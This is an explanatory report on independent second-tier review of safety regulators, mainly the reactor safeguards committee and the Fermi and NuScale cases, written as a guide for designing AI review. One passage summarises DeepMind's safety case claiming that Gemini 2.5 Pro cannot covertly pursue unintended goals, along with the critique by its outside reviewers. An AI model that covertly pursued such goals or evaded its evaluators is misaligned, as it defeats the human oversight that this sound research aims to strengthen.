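# Independent second-tier review of safety regulators: reactor, drug and aircraft committees, and what an equivalent for AI review would need

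## What is a second-tier review body, and what is it meant to catch?

Before a company can start up a new reactor, sell a new medicine or deliver a new airliner, it has to persuade a regulator that the product is safe enough. In practice, that means persuading the regulator's technical staff, a fairly small group of engineers, physicians and statisticians. The two sides meet for months, often years, to settle which tests will count, how many patients a trial needs and how much margin a component must have. Then the company runs the tests, and the same staff judge the results.

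First-tier review is this examination by the people who deal directly with the company. Some fields also have a second-tier body, a group of experts separate from the first-tier staff that examines the staff's conclusions before or after the decision and reports to someone higher up. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) does this for US reactors, advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do it for some drugs, and expert boards reviewed aircraft certification after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the first tier is made up of AI review teams, which are government institutes, regulators' units or outside evaluators that examine a developer's model or safety argument directly.

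A second review takes time and scarce expertise. The argument for doing one starts with what the company and the regulator's staff agree on before any results exist.

### Safety cases and early agreement

In many industries the two sides negotiate over a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its main claim is broken down by arguments into smaller claims, which are supported by test results, calculations or operating experience. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to build or release.

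Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that the model could cause such harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a working awareness of its own situation, and uses a set of proxy tasks for those abilities as evidence. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the document. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) report that the safety case did not define "severe harm". They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth, because a faulty CrowdStrike software update that nobody had hidden crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024.

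Starting review early has several advantages. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, with testing as only one step. A reviewer who first appears at the end can reject a product but can do little to improve it. Early agreement also sets the standard for passing before anyone knows the results, and it keeps the company from spending years on evidence that the staff will reject. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* about evaluators who work inside AI companies. If both sides agree beforehand on access, independence and the handling of secrets, the evaluators are more likely to see enough to reach a credible view, and the developer can manage its legal and security risks.

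A reviewer who helped choose a test has a stake in it. If the test later looks weak, saying so means admitting a mistake and telling the company that it spent money on bad advice. A weak requirement can also enter the plan at the start, when there are no data yet, and everyone can then follow the plan to a poor result. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a rubber-stamping exercise.

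### Accommodation, blind spots and honest disagreement

Accommodation happens when a regulator's staff, after dealing with a company, accept a weaker requirement, plan or body of evidence than the rules or the risk warrant. This doesn't require corruption. Suppose the rules require a hundred-hour test of an emergency cooling pump at full temperature. The company's test rig can hold that temperature for only forty hours, and a new rig would delay the project by a year. After eight months of meetings, the staff accept a forty-hour test plus a calculation that covers the rest. They know this evidence is weaker, and they learned about the company's schedule during the meetings but nothing new about the pump.

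A shared blind spot is a problem that the company and the staff both failed to see, even though the staff conceded nothing. Suppose the pump is tested for the full hundred hours, but in clean water. In a real emergency it would draw river water thick with silt, and nobody on either side has thought of this.

A pump might run for a hundred hours in silty water and vibrate slightly towards the end. The regulator's staff judge the vibration harmless and record their reasons, but another competent engineer would have asked for a redesign after seeing the same trace. This honest difference of judgement isn't evidence that the staff have become too lenient.

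The two problems need different remedies. Accommodation calls for a reviewer who did not sit through the eight months and has no stake in the compromise. Silt calls for different knowledge, because a second panel of pump engineers with the same training as the first may well miss it too. It helps with both problems if reviewers, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, and how serious that harm would be, before they read the developer's answer.

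In real files the three are hard to tell apart. A staff report explains why the evidence suffices, and has no natural place to record that the staff wanted more evidence in March and settled for less in November. A reviewer therefore needs a paper trail to call something an accommodation, ideally an earlier staff position, a later and weaker one, and no new evidence in between.

### How it differs from courts, investigators, auditors and in-house checks

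A court or appeal board generally acts when somebody brings a complaint, and it mostly considers whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons. When a regulator accommodates a firm it oversees, the two know the most about it, but neither has cause to complain. Neighbours, patients or rival firms might complain if they find out. Accident investigators can expose an accommodation in great detail, but only after people have been harmed.

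An auditor hired by the company is more similar to a second-tier body and more easily confused with one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluators of AI systems typically work at a company's invitation or for its fee, and that the company controls the terms either way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk of depending on revenue from the firms one evaluates, and compares it to the position of credit-rating agencies paid by bond issuers before 2008. A legal mandate does not remove this problem. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, but in the wording that Charnock and colleagues quote, the developer itself must "retain a third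 party".

Even if the money came from somewhere else, the auditor would still belong to the first tier, because it deals directly with the developer, asks for access, argues about scope and hears the developer's side daily. A second-tier body would examine the auditor's conclusions.

Agencies also have internal checks, such as supervisors, peer reviewers and procedures for dissent. The FDA has a Scientific Dispute Resolution programme through which its scientists can formally contest a decision in writing. The Federation of American Scientists, in *FDA Staff and Leadership Disagreements and the Role of the AdComm*, points out that the programme's best practices are optional for the agency's individual centres. A more basic limit is that such a procedure needs a dissenter, and a team that has agreed on a compromise has no dispute to send upwards. The boundary between internal checks and second-tier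 review is not sharp, though. A panel of agency employees would meet the definition of a second-tier body if they had never dealt with the company and reported to someone above the staff's own managers.

### "Advisory", "statutory" and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The ACRS and the FDA's committees make recommendations, and an official decides whether to follow them. Both come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, whose current text is U.S. Congress' *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022). Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, only the President or a federal officer may decide what action to take on a committee's advice.

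A statutory committee is one that a statute requires to exist. Agencies can also create discretionary committees on their own authority, which last only as long as the agency wants them. A statute required 58 percent of the 1,021 federal committees that existed in fiscal year 2023 (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). A committee's legal basis matters in practice because administrations do dissolve committees. The second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a *Nature* count cited in KMUW's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). One of them, on long COVID, never met. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

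The law can require a committee to exist without requiring the agency to send it anything to review. It requires both for the ACRS. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists reviewing new reactor facilities among the committee's minimum duties under the Atomic Energy Act. The FDA has much more choice about which products its committees review.

The Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it has to perform. Its advice must be its own independent judgement, without improper influence from the appointing authority or any special interest. These two requirements can conflict. Some members serve as special government employees, outside experts who work no more than 130 days a year, disclose their finances and give their own best judgement. Others serve as representatives of an industry, a union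 or a patient group. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest, because speaking for an interest is their job.

Meetings are open by default. The agency announces them in advance, and members of the public may attend and file statements. An agency head can close part of a meeting, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing. The committee keeps detailed minutes, which its chair certifies, and the public can inspect transcripts, working papers and drafts, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. In 2020, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some committees did not meet the requirements on minutes.

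Unless its founding statute provides otherwise, an agency committee can meet only with the agency's approval, even if its purpose is to question that agency. A designated federal officer must call or approve each meeting, approve the agenda and attend, and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest.

### Five conditions for a second tier to work

For a second-tier body to stop a bad decision, five things all have to happen.

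1. The matter reaches the body. This step is the referral, and either the law requires it or the agency chooses it.
2. The body sees the evidence, including whatever the staff's summary leaves out.
3. It finds the problem.
4. It says so on the record, in a letter, vote or transcript that outsiders can read and date.
5. The decision-maker responds, by changing course or by giving reasons for not doing so.

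Because every step is necessary, the probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds four times in five when the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If an agency refers only one in ten of the cases that need a second look, the committee can catch at most one in ten, however good it is.

Accommodation is especially hard to catch when a committee sees only the cases referred to it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA convenes committees, which are expensive, when there is substantial uncertainty or disagreement about the data. A settled compromise produces neither, so the file with the forty-hour pump test looks routine to the staff who made the compromise.

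Limited access to evidence hindered Barrett and colleagues. DeepMind's paper included no model of the system under review and no hazard analysis, and it did not specify which teams inside Google would use the AI model. The reviewers could criticize the argument, but had to reconstruct much of what should have supported it.

US law is weakest on requiring a response to a committee's advice. When a committee that advises the President publishes its recommendations, the President or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government will do about them, or why it will do nothing. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the Act gives other committees no similar right. An official may have good grounds for overruling a panel of experts, and stating them openly is enough to meet the fifth condition.

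### What counts as a catch

A second-tier body makes a catch when it raises a material problem that the staff had accepted or missed, and the record shows that it did so before others forced the issue. An objection that follows a crash, a leak or a newspaper investigation does not count. A problem is material if it would change the decision, a condition attached to it, or the evidence that the agency demands. The staff's position has to be visible in something they wrote or said before the committee spoke, since repeating the staff's own doubts is not a catch.

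In the pump example, the committee makes a catch if it writes to ask why forty hours is enough before the agency issues the licence. A question about silt also counts. A vote against the staff over the vibration is a disagreement, and becomes a catch only if later evidence supports the committee. A catch has to meet only the first four conditions, so it counts even if nobody listened. The fifth condition determines whether it did any good.

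The test is strict, and it will miss some of what a committee achieves. Staff who know that outside experts will read their report may insist on the hundred hours from the beginning, and no document will show that the committee influenced them. The test can also make a committee look better than it is, because a panel that objects to everything will sometimes be right. A count of catches therefore means little unless it is compared with the problems the same committee let through and the objections that proved unfounded.

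## How does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review a reactor?

The ACRS is older than the regulatory staff whose work it now checks. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. In 1950 it added a second group to advise on reactor sites. The two groups' responsibilities overlapped, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the ACRS.

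Teller's committee had very little operating experience to work from. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1985), the members asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it, then tried to think of a worse one themselves. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had not considered, they judged the analysis inadequate. One member, an engineer who thought safeguards should rest on experience and not on theory, resigned after the first meeting. Hossein Nourbakhsh, an adviser in the ACRS office, repeats Teller's remark that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, as a traffic cop in Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023).

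At first, these part-time consultants were the AEC's main reviewers of reactor hazards. Then a 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies, and the consultants could no longer keep up with the work. The full committee met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, compared with twenty times in the six years to 1953. In April 1955 the AEC created a full-time hazards staff. At the end of that year it still consisted of a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries, but a year later it had fourteen professionals. As the staff grew, the committee moved from first-tier to second-tier review.

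### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium under Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. A breeder makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes. This one's coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The plant was to supply a hundred megawatts of electricity, while the AEC's own experience with breeders came mostly from the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, a small machine in Idaho that supplied 1.7 megawatts.

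A reactor should lose reactivity as it heats up, because this makes it partly self-regulating. Under some conditions the Idaho reactor gained reactivity as it heated up, so heat could produce more heat. On 29 November 1955, scientists ran an experiment that they knew might cause a meltdown, and part of the core melted in an incident that lasted about two seconds.

The committee had been talking to the company since March 1955, ten months before the application. A subcommittee of three under Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, accepted the site early on and did not insist on a prototype elsewhere, but it urged more testing. The full committee met on 3 June 1956 and sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager three days later. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it found too little information to give assurance that the company could run the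 reactor at that site without danger to the public.

The committee asked the company to demonstrate that the Idaho reactor's dangerous response to heat could not occur in the new design. It also asked for experiments to establish whether the containment building would survive an accident in which the core melted and fell together into a new critical mass. If that work could not settle the matter, the committee wanted the AEC to turn a larger experimental breeder that it was still designing into a true prototype of the Detroit plant. The committee doubted that enough data would arrive in time for the company's schedule.

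The members had agreed unanimously on the wording, but their confidence varied widely. Brooks told the AEC's staff that he was about 95 percent confident and that some colleagues were as low as 50. In a later letter he gave what he considered the one serious safety argument against a licence, which was that new technologies produce surprises, often in matters of "apparently trivial detail", and that a prototype is the way to find them. The argument concerns shared blind spots, since separate experiments test only for problems that somebody has thought of.

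### What the AEC did with the report

The AEC treated the committee's letter as an internal document, but its conclusions became public within a month. On 28 June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip at a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not decided whether to grant a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions into the record while arguing for more research money.

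Senator Clinton Anderson demanded the full letter. He chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The AEC offered it only with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. The agency also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. But Harold Price, who ran licensing, had given the company a copy in mid-June. When the commissioners learned this in October, they released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

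Meanwhile the company amended its application and promised many of the tests the committee wanted. Price's staff then answered the committee point by point. They agreed that the information was insufficient and that the problems might take longer to solve than the company planned, but they expected solutions before the reactor ran. In early August the AEC granted the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, and inserted the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance explained that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do" (quoted in Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*). He said that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme.

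Vance seems to have admitted that the agency accepted weaker evidence for the sake of the timetable, but the rules allowed this. A construction permit let the company build the reactor but not run it, and an AEC regulation let an applicant supply missing technical information later. Three unions challenged the permit. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), ruling that the AEC could leave its definitive safety finding until the operating licence.

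That defence is legally sound but weaker in practice, because a regulator will find it much harder to refuse a finished reactor than a drawing. The company had already spent eight million dollars by June 1956, before it broke ground. The Court would not assume that the AEC would give way later, but Walker and Wellock are less trusting. In their account, AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety questions would be resolved than that companies would build reactors.

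The episode probably does not count as a catch, because the staff had set out no written position before the committee's letter, and when they did, they accepted most of its list of problems. The staff and the committee disagreed about whether to start building before those problems were resolved. The committee did get a set of promised experiments into the application, and it left a dated document against which outsiders could judge the permit.

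### The 1957 statute

Before 1957 the AEC could decide which applications the committee saw. In December 1956, while the Fermi dispute continued, the commissioners authorized notices of proposed permits for two smaller reactors that the committee had not reviewed. Price assured them that his division would consult the committee before the reactors operated.

Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 to take that choice away. The bill made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to review every application for a power reactor or a test facility, made its reports public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all of this. Price had argued that publication would make safety reports less candid, and Commissioner Willard Libby had feared that good people would leave the committee if their individual positions became known. Mazuzan and Walker report that the committee's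 own members agreed to let Congress see certain past reports, but that most did not want this to become customary.

The AEC gave way because Anderson attached his reforms to a bill it badly wanted. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in August 1957, provided government insurance against a major reactor accident, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago without it. When a 1974 law replaced the AEC's regulatory arm with the NRC, the committee moved to the new agency intact.

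Two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act define the committee today. Section 29 (*42 USC 2039*) allows up to fifteen members, appointed by the NRC's commissioners (the Commission) for four-year terms. The members choose their own chairman and receive a fee for each day they work. The committee must review the safety studies and licence applications referred to it, and advise the Commission on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. Section 182b covers which applications must be referred. According to the NRC, the two provisions together require the committee to review, at a minimum, new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards, and the Commission may assign it more work. In May 2025 Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the committee's work back to that minimum.

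For new reactors, then, the law settles the referral, and even an application on which company and staff agree completely goes to the committee.

### One review, from application to reply

The committee often starts looking at a design before the company applies. The NRC encourages companies to discuss new designs early, and the committee has held its own pre-application meetings since at least the late 1980s to learn how a design works and identify the topics that need closer attention. Brooks's subcommittee, for example, met the Detroit company twice before it submitted its application. These meetings have the advantages of early review, but they also bring the committee closer to the position of the staff, since a member who has discussed a design for two years has had time to get used to its weaknesses.

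Once the company applies, the NRC's staff examine the application, send questions and negotiate over the answers. They then draft the safety evaluation report, which gives their findings on whether the design meets the rules. For a large application, the report comes in chapters, and the committee can review each one as it appears.

A subcommittee of a few members with relevant expertise, often joined by a consultant, does the detailed work. It questions the applicant's engineers and the NRC's reviewers in the same public session. A member can ask the applicant why it chose an assumption and then ask the reviewers why they accepted it, with both answers on the transcript. This is probably the best point in the process to find out whether the reviewers accommodated the applicant, because the reviewers have to defend to experts a position they may have reached in private.

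The subcommittee reports its findings to the full committee rather than advising the Commission directly. The full committee hears shorter presentations and then drafts a letter. In 1956 the members drafted it in a closed session. Outsiders can now watch much of the drafting too, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act presumes that meetings are open.

The committee sends its finished letter to the NRC's chairman or, on some matters, to the executive director for operations, who runs the staff. The letter contains the committee's conclusions and recommendations, and any member who disagrees can attach separate comments. This is an improvement on 1956, when members whose confidence ranged from 50 to 95 percent agreed to the phrase "impossible to say" and the AEC had to ask Brooks what it meant.

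The committee's letters usually do more than approve or reject a plant. In 1964 it reviewed a plant proposed for Malibu, California, where consultants disagreed about how high a tsunami might reach. According to Nourbakhsh, the committee declined to settle the dispute and instead listed protections, including waterproofed emergency power at a suitable height. It wrote that the plant would be adequately protected if the company provided them. For the Dresden-2 reactor in Illinois, the committee supported construction but sent a separate general report on the safety of reactor pressure vessels. This let it press a concern about the whole industry without holding up the plant that had prompted it.

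The staff reply in writing, saying which recommendations they accept and why they reject others. The committee can write again if the reply does not satisfy it. The Commission or officials acting for it then decide on the application.

### What the letter can compel

The committee cannot refuse a licence, attach a condition to one or order a test. The Act requires it to review and report on a new reactor, but the Commission does not have to agree with it. Even after 1957, the AEC could lawfully have issued the Fermi permit if it had first published the committee's doubts and held a hearing.

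Those two requirements give the letter most of its influence. If a commissioner overrules the committee, the public can see it, and opponents of the plant can cite the letter at a hearing. The unions that fought the Fermi permit relied on the committee's report, and several committee members later testified as experts in the case. Vance had anticipated this in 1956, when he told his colleagues that the average layman gave more weight to the committee's opinion than to the scientific facts behind it.

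The company also has a reason to respond, because a critical letter can lead to more questions and delay. In the summer of 1956, when the committee had no statutory standing, the Detroit company took only five weeks to file a programme of experiments. But this influence depends on how much the company and the Commission fear the publicity. They risk little by ignoring a recommendation that interests nobody outside the industry.

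The committee can also exert influence through private bargaining. Price told the commissioners in July 1956 that his staff and the committee argued back and forth until both were satisfied. This may produce better plants, since the committee gets changes that a formal vote might not have won. However, the committee can make concessions too. Published transcripts make such concessions easier to detect than in Price's day, but they cover meetings, not every conversation between the staff and the committee.

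### Where the independence comes from, and where it runs out

The committee's main protection is that it writes directly to the Commission, not through the staff's managers, so a branch chief who dislikes a finding cannot keep it from the people who decide. This protection is weaker when the committee sends its letter to the executive director, who runs the organization it is criticizing.

The committee also has its own office, which plans its meetings, prepares members for technical discussions and deals with applicants. In 1955 it got administrative help from the AEC's hazards staff, whose work it reviewed. Outside consultants add knowledge that members lack. In January 1969, a consultant was the first to ask what would happen if a reactor failed to shut down during an otherwise manageable disturbance.

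These people still work for the agency, however. The NRC says the office's executive director keeps the committee's work "responsive to the needs of the Commission". The office also prepares and manages the committee's budget within the NRC, and its technical branch connects the members with the staff whose work they review.

Gaps in the documents are a bigger limitation. Members read the company's material directly. The NRC's *City of Piqua, Ohio, Power Reactor Project*, for example, lists the builder's preliminary safety report and a supplement among the material the committee had reviewed when it reported on that small reactor in July 1959. But the company wrote those papers to win approval, and they and the staff's report may both omit an earlier, stricter staff position. To find it, a member has to ask for the correspondence or happen to ask the right question in a meeting.

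Members' limited time makes this harder. In its 2026 call for candidates, the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee*, the NRC asks members for about 100 days a year and allows pay for no more than 130. They spread those days over every application and proposed standard before the committee, while a staff reviewer may spend months on one part of one design. Members therefore have to choose what to examine, and the staff's report is the natural guide. The committee seems aware of the danger. After reviewing the NuScale small reactor, it recommended that examiners of new designs start from a "blank sheet of paper" to avoid bias, much as Teller's group did in 1947.

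The committee's members come from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. People with no connection to the nuclear business rarely know enough to do the job, so the NRC checks candidates' finances and may require them to sell shares or give up contracts. These rules don't address the training that members share with the NRC staff.

In late summer 1956 the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, became Price's deputy for hazards evaluation and kept the chair. For most of a year he helped to direct the first tier of review while leading the second, which worried some of the members. Shortly after the Fermi vote he had told them he thought the AEC had not gone against their advice, although he had just confirmed to Murray that his view of the June letter was unchanged.

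The agency can shape the committee by less blatant means. The Commission selects every member and decides who serves another term, so a member who hopes to stay on depends on the people whose decisions the committee may have to criticize. Section 29 sets a maximum of fifteen members but no minimum, so the Commission can also shrink the committee by leaving seats empty.

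## What has the reactor committee caught, and what has it missed?

At the beginning of 2020 the NRC's staff had nearly finished reviewing a small reactor from NuScale Power, an Oregon company. NuScale had applied at the end of 2016 for a design certification, which approves a standard design that any utility can cite when applying for the combined licence it needs to build and run a plant. After the staff had drafted their safety evaluation report and closed all their own questions, the committee started asking about the water outside the core.

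### How boiling separates boron from water

Each NuScale module is a tall steel vessel with the fuel near the bottom, inside a close-fitting steel containment that stands in a pool. The coolant circulates without pumps. Water heats up in the core, rises through a central chimney called the riser and spills over the top. It then cools as it passes the steam generators and sinks back to the core through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space between the riser and the vessel wall. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the chain reaction. The reactor depends on boron most early in a fuel cycle, when the fuel is fresh.

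In some accidents, emergency valves open between the vessel and the containment. The water in the core boils, the steam condenses on the cold containment wall, and the condensate runs back into the downcomer. Most of the boric acid stays in the boiling water, so after a few hours the core is rich in boron and the downcomer has hardly any.

The core stays shut down as long as the two bodies of water stay apart or mix slowly. If something pushes the diluted water into the core quickly, the fuel suddenly loses much of the neutron absorber around it. The diluted water is also colder, so it slows neutrons better, which promotes the chain reaction. The reactor could restart and its power rise fast enough to damage the fuel.

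NuScale and the staff had both worked on boron for years. In November 2019 NuScale (2019) was still supplementing its answers to the staff's May 2018 request for information, and those answers contained its boron calculations for the first 72 hours after an accident. But the work focused on whether enough boron would stay in the core, which boiling makes more likely for most of the fuel cycle. In slides for the committee, NuScale (2020) listed the natural redistribution of boron among its reasons for not needing a second shutdown system, although the same process removes boron from the downcomer.

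### Who noticed first

On 27 February 2020 NuScale wrote a condition report, the internal record a company makes when it finds an error in its own work. The committee's NuScale subcommittee began a three-day meeting on these subjects on 2 March. From those dates alone, the company seems to have found the problem itself.

However, two people inside the NRC who disagreed about almost everything else both credit the committee with raising the problem first. They were Shanlai Lu, a dissenting engineer in the NRC's reactor office, and the supervisor who answered his dissent. The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation* places the condition report after committee meetings that had noted dilution in the downcomer. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, traces the company's design changes to comments the committee made at a meeting he dates to 18 February.

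The way the committee had organized its work probably helped. In September 2019 it had proposed to concentrate on five subjects that cut across the chapters of the safety report, including boron dilution. Reviewers who read the chapters one at a time can all miss a problem that spans several of them.

Nobody at the March meeting seems to have understood the whole problem yet. According to the NRC transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards NuScale Subcommittee* (2020), Ben Bristol of NuScale told the members that the company had considered adding a boron-injection system but decided the design was safe without one. José March-Leuba, a committee member who specialized in this kind of analysis, objected to a slide claiming that such a system would not make the design safer. But he also expected the operators to get boron into the reactor within 72 hours, even if they had to carry it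 to the top of the core in a bucket. Within three months the committee was worried that the operators might harm the reactor while trying to rescue it.

### A design change and a withheld conclusion

NuScale changed the design that spring, altering the settings that trigger the emergency valves and adding holes in the riser so that boron-rich water could flow into the downcomer and mix. Some members were unconvinced by an early version. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that March-Leuba complained in April that it relied on all ten valves working, which he called "10 single failure points".

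The committee reviewed the staff's accident chapter the same month. An earlier draft of the chapter had contained 34 open items. The ACRS's *Summary Report* (2020) records that the committee agreed the staff had resolved all of them, and that it then added a new one, the boron in the downcomer. This is unusually clear evidence of what a second tier can add, because the problem was not on the list the staff had completed.

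In *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), a letter sent to the NRC's executive director for operations on 1 June, the ACRS declined to reach a final conclusion on the safety of the design until the problem of boron dilution was resolved to its satisfaction. NuScale had estimated the chance of core damage at three in ten billion per module per year, against an NRC benchmark of one in ten thousand. The committee wrote that nobody could substantiate such a large margin while the analysis omitted boron dilution. It also noted that the NRC staff had treated operators' recovery actions as outside the scope of the accident chapter.

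The staff answered a month later in the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020). They promised to keep evaluating how the design changes affected the risk figures, but they responded to the committee's refusal to reach a conclusion only by acknowledging "the ACRS's viewpoint".

### A staff reviewer objects to the fix

NuScale presented the riser holes and the new valve settings to the full committee on 3 June. Members asked what would happen after the emergency valves had opened, when operators tried to bring the plant back to normal. Lu writes that those comments led him to look into the question. On 6 July he completed a report to support a non-concurrence, the NRC's procedure for staff to formally record disagreement with a document the staff is about to issue.

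Lu objected that the fix worked only for the first part of the accident. Once the emergency valves open, the water level drops below the new holes and the downcomer starts to lose its boron again. The operators can then add water in three ways, by injecting it into the riser, spraying it into the top of the vessel or flooding the containment from below. Lu thought each of these could drive diluted water into the core.

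Engineers measure reactivity, a reactor's tendency towards a rising chain reaction, in dollars. Above one dollar, power rises too fast for operators to control. In Lu's preliminary calculations, which other staff were still checking, the spray added about 21 dollars in less than a minute, and the flooding added the same amount over about 15 minutes. He estimated the chance of core damage at between roughly 3 in 10 million and 3 in 100,000 a year.

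Lu multiplied the yearly chance of the emergency valves opening (at least 1 in 1,000), the share of the fuel cycle with enough boron to matter (a third) and the chance that operators add water wrongly (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100). With the valve figure at its minimum, the result is at most about 3 in a million, a tenth of the upper end of his range. He may have allowed for the valves opening more often. Even the upper end was below the NRC's benchmark, although it was about 100,000 times NuScale's estimate.

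The supervisor rejected the non-concurrence point by point. The supervisor argued that starting any of these systems would take several deliberate steps, so doing it at a dangerous moment would be a kind of operator error that the accident chapter does not cover. The staff had considered such errors in their separate review of the plant's overall risk. For that review, the NRC's research office had looked for ways a surge of water could damage the core. It found one that might, but only if a pipe broke, the control rods failed to go in, the emergency valves failed to open on demand, and the operators reduced the pressure by some other means and then injected water unusually fast. The researchers also expected boiling to keep the water circulating and mixing inside the module.

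Much of the technical dispute is about this mixing. Lu calculated that if some of the boron stayed in the riser instead of returning to the core, the reactor could restart within about 20 hours even with every control rod inserted. The supervisor relied on test data showing that the water above the point where boiling starts is well mixed. The supervisor had also taken part in the October 2019 audit at NuScale's offices, where the staff went through many of the same questions. The supervisor therefore knew the subject but did not bring a fresh view to it, and the NRC, following its internal procedure, had sent a complaint about the staff's judgement to someone who shared that judgement.

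Lu also accused the staff, in effect, of accommodating NuScale. He wrote that they "relaxed the review requirements" for very small leaks because NuScale had told them operators could inject boron after such a leak. The NRC supervisor denied it. According to the evaluation, NuScale made that argument in May 2020, but the staff rejected it and demanded an analysis that did not rely on operators. The staff then calculated that in one scenario the water could fall below the riser holes early, and they accepted that scenario by "discretion". Analysts normally assume that the most powerful control rod sticks outside the core, but here the staff assumed that all the rods would go in, because they thought the combination of events very unlikely.

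### Approval, with recovery left for later

The committee finished its review at its meeting of 21–24 July. The ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), dated 29 July, recommended that the NRC approve the design. The committee found that the changes prevented a restart up to the moment the emergency valves opened.

The committee's description of the hazard after that moment was close to Lu's. In a range of accidents, the boron in the downcomer would fall within a few hours to below the level needed to prevent a restart. Operators trying to recover could send this low-boron water into the core, and they would have no instrument showing where the boron was. The committee wanted a stronger technical basis for concluding that a safe way to recover existed. It left this to whichever company later applied for a combined licence, and asked to review the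 result. It also told the NRC's chairman that it did "not completely agree" with the staff's finding that NuScale had dealt adequately with boron in its risk assessment.

Eight weeks after refusing to reach a conclusion until the problem was resolved to its satisfaction, the committee backed approval with part of the problem unresolved. Its reasons were that nobody could build a plant with the certification alone, and that neither the operating procedures nor the rest of the plant existed yet. The AEC had defended the Fermi construction permit in much the same way in 1956.

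The handling of the steam generators makes the decision harder to defend. The committee and the staff both doubted that NuScale understood unstable flow in the generators, and the staff proposed to exclude the integrity of the generators' tubes from what the certification would settle. In comments attached to the ACRS's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), committee member Vesna Dimitrijevic argued that the problem was too important to postpone beyond certification. The July letter listed three such exclusions, but not boron dilution. The NRC would therefore settle the hardware relevant to boron dilution, and a future owner would have to write procedures that made it safe or ask for a design change.

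The staff replied on 25 August. Scientific American reported that the agency planned to assess the unfinished items when someone applied to build a plant. A NuScale spokesperson told the magazine that the company and the staff had examined boron dilution "in great detail" and had both found the design safe.

March-Leuba was less sure about the detail. His 19 October memo to the committee's chairman, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), described how rising water would eventually spill over the top of the riser again, restart the natural circulation and sweep pockets of diluted water into the core. To his knowledge, neither NuScale nor the staff had evaluated most of these scenarios. He also pointed out that the staff's August reply rested on two papers from the NRC's research office, whose results the staff had not covered in detail in their safety report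 or their presentations to the committee. The committee had given its advice in July without a full account of the calculations the staff considered decisive.

The memo came from one member, March-Leuba, who thought it reasonable to wait until the rest of the plant had a design, provided that nobody received a combined licence before a thorough review. On 4 November the ACRS (2020) told the executive director that it disagreed with the staff's reply to three of its recommendations on boron. It asked for no response and planned to return to the subject when a company applied for a licence.

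### Accommodation or blind spot?

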